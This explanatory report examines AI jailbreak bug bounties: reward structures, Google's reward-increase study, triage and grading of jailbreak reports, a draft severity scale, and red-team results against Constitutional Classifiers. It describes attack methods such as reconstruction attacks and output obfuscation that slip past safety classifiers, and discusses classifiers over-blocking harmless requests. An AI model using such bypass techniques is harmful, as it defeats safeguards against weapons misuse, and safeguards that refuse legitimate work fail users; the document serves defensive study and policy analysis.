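Pliny looked for a jailbreak without a bounty, and many other people do the same for fun. These people would search anyway, so a reward only has to give them a reason to write up what they find and send it to the developer instead of posting it. Other people search only if someone pays them. A larger reward might bring in more of them, get them to work longer, or attract skilled people who would otherwise work on something else.

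The developer also competes with other buyers. Someone who finds a jailbreak could offer it to 0DIN, for example. In ordinary software security, the competitors include exploit brokers, who buy flaws to resell them. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties do, but for a much narrower range of flaws.

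### Five ways to divide the money

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe enter a biology bounty. Ana reports a universal jailbreak in the first week, and Ben reports the same technique a day later. Chloe is working on a different technique and needs another month.

If the first person to succeed wins the whole prize, Chloe has no financial reason to continue once Ana has won. OpenAI used this rule for the $25,000 prize in its GPT-5 round. The rule caps the developer's spending and gives entrants a reason to hurry. But the developer learns about only one technique, and Chloe's may still work after Ana's has been blocked. Chloe might not enter at all if she expects Ana to be faster.

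Anthropic instead pays for each new universal jailbreak, which gives Chloe a reason to finish. Ben still gets nothing, although his work was as good as Ana's. The developer has to decide when two techniques count as the same, and Ana may try to present one discovery as several. Duplicates are becoming more common in ordinary security bounties. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many as in 2023, now that researchers use AI agents to find flaws and write reports. If jailbreak hunters start using similar tools, more of them will go unpaid for duplicates, as Ben did, and their pay per hour will fall even if the advertised reward stays the same.

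A sliding scale pays more for better findings. Anthropic uses one to pay for each new finding, and OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial wins in its biology bounty. A participant whose technique gets only vague answers can therefore report it now for less money instead of spending weeks improving it while the weakness remains unfixed. However, Anthropic pays more for detailed and accurate answers, which gives participants a reason to extract more dangerous information than they need to show that the safeguards failed.

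Public contests such as Gray Swan's often use a leaderboard and pay entrants by rank. Each extra success can raise an entrant's rank, so people keep working after their first one. But if every success earns the same points, an entrant may do better by finding ten easy attacks than one difficult attack. The organiser can give more points for harder targets if it knows in advance which ones are hard.

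Loyalty bonuses pay regular participants more. OpenAI added a five-tier loyalty scheme to its security bounty in November 2026, according to Pogorelec. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, an exceptional flaw has a base reward of up to $100,000, which OpenAI multiplies by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality. With both bonuses, someone in the top loyalty tier can receive up to $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15. A newcomer with no loyalty bonus would get up to $149,500 for the same report.

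Regular participants know the product and how to write a useful report, so a company has good reason to keep them. But a loyalty bonus seems less useful for finding jailbreaks if the developer mainly wants approaches that its regular testers haven't thought of.

### What a $25,000 prize pays per hour

In a hypothetical example, a developer offers a single prize of $25,000, and 100 equally skilled people each spend 40 hours trying to win it. There is a 50% chance that someone wins. On average, the developer pays out $12,500, or $125 per entrant, which is about $3 per hour of work.

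If the developer doubles the prize to $50,000 but the same people enter and work the same hours, their expected pay doubles to $250, or $6.25 an hour. The chance that anyone finds a jailbreak is still 50%, so the developer pays twice as much on average for the same search.

The larger prize might attract another 100 people. If they only repeat what the others try, the chance that someone succeeds stays at 50% and each entrant's expected pay falls back to $125. If their attempts are independent of the others', the chance that all 200 people fail is 25% (0.5 × 0.5), so the chance that someone succeeds rises to 75%. Each entrant can then expect $187.50, or about $4.70 an hour, and the developer can expect to pay $37,500, three times as much as in the original contest.

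Real entrants differ in skill. Someone with a 10% chance of winning the original prize could expect to earn $2,500 on average, or $62.50 an hour, while most others could expect very little. A single large prize can therefore attract the best people if they know how good they are. Others may enter out of curiosity, or because a win would help them find a job.

### Google's reward increase in July 2024

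Wang and colleagues, all at Google Research, studied what happened when Google raised the rewards in its main security bounty, which had barely changed since 2013. Google sorts flaws into tiers by the sensitivity of the affected product. The maximum reward for Tier 0, which covers Google's most sensitive domains and flaws with global impact, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for Tier 3, which covers the least sensitive products, stayed the same.

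The team counted the distinct, confirmed security flaws that outsiders reported each month from January 2023 to December 2024, covering 18 months before the reward increase and six months from July 2024 onwards. The count included 957 flaws from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used 367 flaws from 199 researchers in two other Google bounties whose reward tables had not changed. They left out flaws found through special grants and in-person events, and ended the study before 2025, when AI tools became common in bug hunting and several other companies raised their rewards.

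The study used three measures of a valuable report: whether the flaw was in Tier 0, whether reviewers rated it high or critical in severity, and whether they marked the report as having exceptional merit. The elasticity for each group is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. In the exceptional-merit group, the number of flaws rose by 211% and the average payment by 157%, giving an elasticity of 1.34.

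| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Working back from the paper's percentages gives about six Tier 0 flaws in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. With so few flaws, the elasticity of 7.24 is very uncertain, but the direction of the change is fairly clear.

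The evidence that the higher rewards caused the change is also strongest for Tier 0. Wang and colleagues fitted separate trends to the months before and after the increase, and tested whether the number of flaws jumped in July. They found a jump of about 2.3 flaws a month for Tier 0 (p = 0.028), but no statistically significant jump for all flaws together (p = 0.27). The two comparison bounties showed no significant change in any type of flaw.

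Multiplying the monthly counts by the average payments suggests that Google spent about $53,000 a month before the reward increase and $202,000 after it. Google therefore spent almost four times as much to get 37% more flaws, so the increase was worthwhile mainly if it valued the additional Tier 0 and high-merit reports highly.

The team then separated veteran researchers, who had submitted at least one report before the increase, from newcomers, who submitted their first report afterwards. Veterans found more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws than before, which suggests that they shifted to the targets that now paid best. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but more of them were highly productive in their first six months. None of these productive newcomers had moved from another Google bounty.

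Wang and colleagues suggest two kinds of participant. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make reporting it worth their time. Professional researchers earn much of their income this way and choose their targets partly by how much they pay. A large increase in rewards would then affect mostly the professionals, which fits the data. But the team didn't know who worked full-time or who had come from other companies' bounties.

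Average payments in the comparison bounties rose by 76% although their reward tables had not changed. This makes the elasticities harder to interpret, because a change in the average payment can reflect a different mix of flaws as well as higher prices. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024. When the team removed cloud flaws from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained. The study could not show how many of these flaws Google's own engineers would have found anyway.

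### Why jailbreaks may respond differently

Researchers in Google's bounty could choose among many targets. After the payment increase, the share of flaws in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google products, roughly halved, so researchers may have shifted some of their work from there to Tier 0. A biology bounty mostly pays for one kind of finding, so extra effort has to come from outside the programme or from participants working longer.

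Anyone can send a report to Google's main bounty, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who can enter their biology programmes. A higher reward may attract better applicants, but it only improves the search if the company recognises and admits them.

Google publishes a table of maximum rewards for each type of flaw and product. Its reviewers can adjust the amount, but the table gives researchers some idea of what a finding is worth. Someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic knows only that the reward is "up to" $35,000 and that the company judges the finding at its sole discretion. Raising the maximum may have less effect if participants don't expect to receive it.

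The supply of findings may differ too. When Google fixes a flaw, the next researcher has to find another. Tier 0 and high-merit reports tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier flaws. Jailbreaks may not run out this way, since a fix can miss a variant. But if a developer's classifiers are strong enough, even a very large reward may produce no universal jailbreak.

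The study also predates the AI tools that have since changed bug hunting. In 2026 Google cut the base reward for memory safety flaws (errors in how a program uses memory) in its Chrome browser to $500. SecurityWeek reported complaints that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size. In October Google quadrupled the base rates for these flaws, according to *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026). If AI tools also make jailbreaks easier to find, the same reward will buy more reports than it did in 2024, though many may be duplicates.

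OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026. In the same announcement, it added a new model and made the programme permanent, so comparing submissions from before and after would not isolate the effect of the larger reward.

### What the programmes offer and what they pay

The table shows the highest advertised rewards. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the amounts for their biology bounties, and SecurityWeek reported the maximum for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. SecurityWeek also reported that Google's AI bounty pays its top reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that bonuses for quality and novelty can raise that reward to $30,000.

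| Programme | Main findings it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | New universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 (previously $25,000) |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other kinds of abuse | $7,500 |
| Google, AI products | Attacks on users' accounts and data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
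| OpenAI, security | Ordinary security flaws | $172,000 with bonuses |

OpenAI's security bounty offers up to $100,000 before bonuses, twice as much as the company pays for a universal biology jailbreak. OpenAI raised the security limit from $20,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Security researchers can take their skills to many companies that pay well, so OpenAI may have to offer more to attract them, and the amounts don't necessarily show which finding it considers more dangerous.

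Most participants earn far less than the maximum. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI paid the company Parameter Labs $5,000, under the old rates, for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that $171,925 is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid such a sum. In another of OpenAI's illustrations, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577.

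Google received about 150 reports of AI flaws in 2024 and paid $55,000 for them, according to MediaPost. That is about $370 per report, or roughly $2,200 for each of the one in six that led to important improvements. Google (2025) reported that its separate bounty for abuse and misuse of its products paid more than $290,000 for over 250 valid findings in 2024, or about $1,160 each. Both sums are small beside the $11.8 million that Google paid through all its bounties that year. That total rose to $17.1 million in 2025, according to heise online's *Google*.

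### The complaint about OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticizes OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty for rewarding only six reports, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. The essay is undated, but it describes the GPT-5.5 biology bounty as still offering $25,000, so it must date from between April and early July 2026. OpenAI may have rewarded more reports since then.

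The essay also dates the programme's start to July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public programme on 25 March 2026 (26 March according to Infosecurity Magazine). The July date may come from confusion with the ChatGPT agent biology bounty, which opened that month, or a private version of the programme may have existed earlier. If the March date is right, OpenAI had rewarded six reports in less than four months, which is less surprising than six in about a year.

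Bugcrowd's $250 average describes at most five of the programme's six rewards. The average covers the later three-month period, and because $250 is also the programme's minimum, every reward in that period must have been $250. A few days after the launch, however, Quinn reported Bugcrowd figures of two rewards averaging $500 in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. At least one of those two rewards must have been above the minimum and therefore fallen outside the three-month period.

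Payments were still low. When Quinn wrote, OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 reports, and its average payout over the previous three months was $590.95. Pringle had reported an average more than twice as high on the program's first day in 2023.

The essay considers three explanations for the low count: OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be rejecting reports to save money. Its author thinks the first is the most likely. The programme's narrow scope could also explain the count, since its rules exclude jailbreaks and require prompt injections to work at least half the time. OpenAI can also move reports to its security bounty, so some valid ones may be counted there instead.

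The number of rewards alone can't settle this. The essay recommends that developers also publish examples of accepted and rejected reports.

Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty from 1 December 2026 if they earn at least $10,000, once it has fixed the flaw and at least 30 days have passed. If OpenAI used the same threshold, it would not automatically publish any reports from its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays at most $7,500.

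## Checking, grading and repairing what is reported

Suppose Ana, from the earlier example, sends a developer a universal jailbreak for biology. The developer has to decide whether her report is valid, whether it is new and how urgently to act on it. Security teams call this triage. If the report passes, staff grade how dangerous the jailbreak is, repair the safeguards and test the repair.

### Reproducing the attack and checking that it is new

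Staff first run Ana's prompt on the version of the system she attacked, because the developer may have changed its classifiers since then, and a prompt that fails today could have worked yesterday. Under its security bounty rules, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. For a jailbreak, that detail would include the prompt's exact wording, the date, and the number of attempts and successes.

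Checking for novelty is harder because two prompts can exploit the same weakness without sharing a sentence. A better test than comparing their texts is whether one repair stops both. If engineers retrain a classifier on Ana's attack and it also blocks Ben's, the two attacks probably exploit the same weakness. If Chloe's attack still works, it is probably new.

The attack may also work on other companies' models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that two US agencies check this centrally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on models across the industry. A finder could then send one report instead of several, but the agencies would hold a valuable collection of working attacks.

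### Reports written by AI

AI tools have made writing a report much less work than checking one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, ended the project's bounty in January 2026 for this reason. In earlier years more than 15% of the reports described real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. If each report takes an hour to check, the work needed to find one real flaw rose from about seven hours to at least twenty. Stenberg hoped that removing the money would discourage people from sending poorly researched reports, many of them written with AI.

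The rise in duplicates at Google is a different problem, because a filter for false reports would not remove accurate reports of flaws that somebody else has already found.

A false claim about a jailbreak is fairly easy to expose, because a script can run the prompt and record the answers. Variants that work could be a bigger burden, because someone with an AI tool can reword one successful jailbreak in hundreds of ways, and the developer then has to work out how many separate weaknesses they represent.

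0DIN, which buys jailbreaks that work on other companies' models, has finders do some of the checking. *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an automated test that finders can run on their results before submitting them. A result needs a score of at least 70% to qualify. The test should reduce hopeless reports, but it also lets finders adjust an answer until it passes.

### Judging whether an answer is dangerous

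A grader has to decide whether the answers Ana obtained would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic gives much of this work to language models, using a method called rubric grading:

1. A model without safeguards answers each test question.
2. A language model lists the details that often recur in those answers, such as a temperature or a type of procedure.
3. Language models check the jailbroken answer against the list.
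4. The answer counts as harmful if it contains at least half as many of the listed details as the unguarded model's answer.

Grading with this rubric is quick and consistent, but it measures how closely an answer resembles what the unguarded model would have written. If the unguarded model often repeats the same mistake, the rubric gives points for that mistake. An answer that describes a different method could fail even if the method would work. An answer could also name the right materials, get the proportions wrong and still pass, because it loses only a point or two for the error.

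The same pass mark can also be harder to reach on one question than on another. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the scores from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two of the questions had a pass mark of four points. The unguarded model averaged 9.6 points on one and 4.4 on the other, so an entrant needed about 42% of the unguarded model's average to pass the first and 91% to pass the second.

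A human expert can notice wrong proportions in a set of instructions, but experts are scarce and slow, and may misjudge what a beginner would find useful. A virologist might dismiss an answer as textbook material even though it would save a novice weeks of reading. Following the instructions in a laboratory would be the most direct check on their accuracy, but it would be dangerous and often illegal.

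Developers can get indirect evidence by measuring how much a jailbreak impairs the model. Anthropic applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with known answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker using either would get many wrong answers without knowing which ones were wrong. This test doesn't require anyone to handle dangerous material, but accuracy on exam-style questions may be a poor guide to the quality of laboratory instructions.

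A sensible approach would be to have AI graders screen every submission and experts read the answers that would earn a payment or prompt a major repair. The experts should also read a sample of the submissions that the AI graders reject, or nobody will find out which rejections were wrong.

### Anthropic's severity scale

A developer with several confirmed jailbreaks has to choose which to repair first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. It developed the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

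| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even expert hackers | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and types of attack | It works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | A single prompt works on the first or second try | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
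| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore produce output that helps expert hackers and still be hard for them to use.

Reviewers start with capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because no repair is likely soon, because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed one, or because a single output is dangerous enough to require a response.

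Anthropic's Log4Shell example has three versions. Two are set in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, so the capability gain is above zero and the scoring continues. A technique that could find only this flaw would score zero for breadth, and it would also score zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter kept it secret. The total might then look modest given how many organisations used the software. The reviewers could raise the level, because a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so.

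In the third version, set today, the capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

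Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still used the scale's terms in September, reporting no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

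### Criticisms of the scale

The draft resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that organisations relied on CVSS too heavily. It cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair requirements on CVSS and adopted a method that also considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw.

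Resilient Cyber's main objection is that Anthropic's scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic can't know every customer's circumstances, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, judging by what happened with CVSS.

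CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth, the main addition, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Depth seems worth including for hacking, because a serious intrusion usually takes many steps and a jailbreak that fails after the first answer is much less useful.

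0DIN's 0-to-10 scale gives 40% of the weight to how many companies and models a jailbreak affects. Anthropic gives a lower score when other available models can already do the same thing, so the two scales could rank two jailbreaks in opposite orders.

Anthropic's choice makes sense for deciding what to repair first, since blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little. But it means one careless company can lower the severity rating of jailbreaks at all the others. If several popular models will write the same attack code, each developer can correctly report a capability gain of zero, and none of them has a reason to act under the scale.

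The discoverability axis also relies heavily on secrecy. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but someone else may find it independently, as Ben did when he found Ana's jailbreak a day after she did.

The companies that drafted the scale also have an interest in low ratings, especially if governments use those ratings to decide when to restrict a model. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to own the scale and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The article discloses that its author helped found OWASP's competing scoring project. Anthropic is represented in that project too, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the company's influence but not end it.

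### Four kinds of repair

The quickest repair is usually to retrain a classifier. Engineers give a language model the reported jailbreak, have it write many variants, and train the classifier to block them all. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, split by date. After training on variants of the earlier attacks, the classifier let through 0.53% of the later ones, compared with 11% before.

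Splitting the prompts by date makes this a better test than reusing the attacks from training. However, the later attacks came from the same red-teaming effort, so they may have resembled the earlier ones more than a newcomer's attack would. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours more, though Anthropic warned that deploying one could take days.

Some attacks exploit how the safeguards are arranged, and more examples won't help much. The developer then has to redesign the system, which Anthropic expected to take weeks or months.

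A developer can also restrict access, for example by blocking a whole subject for most people and exempting users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic vets such users by hand, looking at whether their organisation is legitimate and how well it protects information. CNAS's options for the most serious cases are requiring everyone to prove their identity and withdrawing the model from the public.

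Monitoring and bans are a fallback for attacks that get through. A classifier that reviews conversations afterwards can be larger and slower than one that must act before the user receives an answer, so it can catch attacks the faster one missed. The developer can then close the account. This works best against someone who needs help over several weeks, and Anthropic expects most would-be weapon makers to use a model that way. It does little if a single answer is enough, and a banned user may open another account.

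Bounties can also test this monitoring, and Anthropic intends its standing programme to do so. If the monitoring flags Ana's account before her report arrives, it might also have caught an attacker using her technique. If it doesn't, Anthropic has to repair the monitoring as well as the weakness she reported.

After any repair, staff should rerun the original prompt, try new variants and check that the system still answers harmless questions. Ana is well placed to help because she knows which changes she would try next. A standing bounty that pays for each new technique gives her a reason to help.

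Even when developers respond quickly, attackers can use a jailbreak until it is fixed. In May 2025 Anthropic forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. It also expected such jailbreaks to make the model's answers somewhat worse.

### How attacks changed the Constitutional Classifiers

The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. It withstood most attacks in its early bounties, but further testing exposed two types of attack that it handled badly. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless when read without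 the request.

The output classifier examined only the answer, and some disguised answers make sense only alongside the request. So rather than train it on more disguises, Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request as the model writes.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the earlier pair. To reduce this, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. In the final design, a probe does the screening. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange.

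Anthropic asked red-teamers to attack each design with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Running cost (first generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
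| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four such attacks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence for the new approach as a whole is stronger. Red-teamers found eight high-risk attacks in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer designs, compared with about 19 expected at the first generation's rate. But the questions and the bounty's terms changed between rounds, so some of the difference may have other causes.

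No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Even if a bounty produces no successful reports, a better-equipped attacker might still succeed.

In its public summary, Anthropic says that the final system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original. That figure comes from comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for an early version in 2025. The reduction is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Anthropic gives for the first generation in its later tests.

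### Blocking a technique and removing a weakness

Training a classifier to recognise one disguise blocks only that technique. Anthropic instead removed a weakness that many disguises had exploited, by showing the classifier the request as well as the answer. An attacker now needs a disguise that works even when the classifier has both.

A repair that reliably blocks a reported attack may not block others of the same type. After Amazon's report about Fable 5, for example, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the figure covers only that technique. To test whether a repair works more broadly, the developer needs new attacks of the same type from people who haven't seen the training examples.

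Fixing one weakness leaves others. CNAS explains that a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from a limited set of examples, so the boundary is approximate and some requests will fall on the wrong side. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Repairs are still useful because developers can make the remaining prompts so hard to find that few attackers succeed.

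### What repairs cost legitimate users

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests. Suppose 20 of a million requests are dangerous. A classifier that catches all 20 and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others will block about 500 harmless requests, or 96% of everything it blocks.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted many more false positives by widening the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It sent blocked requests to a less capable model. CSO reported Anthropic's estimate that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that the system rerouted his routine work on detecting and investigating attacks. Resilient Cyber reported that a request was also rerouted during a search for recent research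 on jailbreaks.

The restrictions on biology were broader still and blocked almost every question at launch. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut these interventions by about 85% in its tests. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People could then get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. The system still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked dangerous requests, but did not publish how many more got through, if any.

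Anthropic announced a further reduction with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives. These measures differ because an intervention can also be a correct block. Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on biology. This is probably the August reduction again, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

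Some of the improvement in cybersecurity may be due to a change in what Anthropic allows. Anthropic now lets every Fable 5.1 user look for flaws in source code, but it had tried to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models could not find. Fable 5.1 still blocks more than Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for a model with stronger hacking abilities.

False positives can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

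Even better classifiers can't always block harmful requests without also blocking legitimate ones. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the prompts in the Fable 5 case worked because they were requests for defensive help, and that a model can't lose this ability without getting worse at fixing bugs. When a defender and an attacker send the same request, a classifier that examines only the words has to treat them alike. To treat them differently, the developer needs to know who is asking. Anthropic has begun to offer looser safeguards to life scientists whose credentials it has checked.

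## What bounties and contests have measured about robustness

A system is robust if its safeguards keep working when people try to get past them. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so developers and contest organisers estimate robustness from a sample of attempts. Some count the hours that skilled people spend without finding a jailbreak, and others calculate the share of attacks that succeed.

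### Anthropic's first classifier tests

Anthropic ran a private bounty that tested its prototype classifiers on ten questions, with a reward of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, or about 16 hours each, and none found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. A filter that blocked every question about chemistry and biology would also have passed this test. The prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic acknowledged that it might not be practical to deploy.

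Anthropic then built a less restrictive version of its classifiers and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Anthropic tested the same 10,000 prompts with and without the classifiers, so the drop in the success rate from 86% to 4.4% shows fairly clearly what the classifiers contributed, though about 440 prompts still worked. The percentages themselves are less informative, because Anthropic included many of the most effective known attacks. An ordinary attacker would not have succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model.

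Anthropic ran a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons from 3 to 10 February 2025. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its results chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out everyone who failed it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four teams passed them on the sixth and seventh days, and HackerOne reports that they shared $55,000. One team had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, which worked on the last question only if the entrant supplied parts of the answer. The other two teams used several separate jailbreaks.

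### What 3,000 hours without a success can show

If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So if a bounty ends after *T* hours without a success, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*, because at any higher rate the chance of finding none would have been less than 5%.

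For the private bounty, *T* was 3,000 hours, so the upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred people working 50 hours each would have about a 99.3% chance of finding one (1 − e⁻⁵). The bounty's result is also consistent with a far lower rate, such as one per 100,000 hours, at which the same group would have about a 5% chance.

The public demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, while the private bounty produced none in 3,000 hours. If the true rate in the private bounty had also been one per 3,700 hours, there would still have been a 44% chance of finding none. The two results therefore don't show that the prototype tested in the private bounty was stronger than the system in the demo.

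The calculation assumes that every hour of work is equally likely to produce a success, which is unrealistic when people differ in skill. Suppose that one person in 200 can find a universal jailbreak within a few days and nobody else ever can. A random group of 183 people would have a 40% chance of containing no such person. In that case the group would never find a universal jailbreak, however many hours it worked, even though the right attacker could find one within days. Careful recruitment makes this less likely, but a developer can't be sure it has recruited the best people.

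It also assumes that participants work independently, but many start with the same well-known techniques, as Ben and Ana did. If two-thirds of the 3,000 hours only repeated what others had tried, the bounty contained about 1,000 hours of distinct work, and the upper bound rises to one jailbreak per 333 hours. Attackers who share partial results could waste less time than bounty participants who work separately.

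The timing of the successes in the demo suggests that the rate isn't constant either. If success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four teams finishing in the last two days would have been under 1%. Participants may have needed several days to learn how the classifiers behaved. Anthropic also announced the cash prizes only on the third day, which may have increased effort later. If people become more effective with practice, 50 hours from one person accomplish more than one hour from each of 50 people.

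Finally, the calculation applies only to the system that people attacked, and developers keep changing their systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may be true if the company removed only false positives, but the hours people spent attacking Fable 5.1 can't confirm it.

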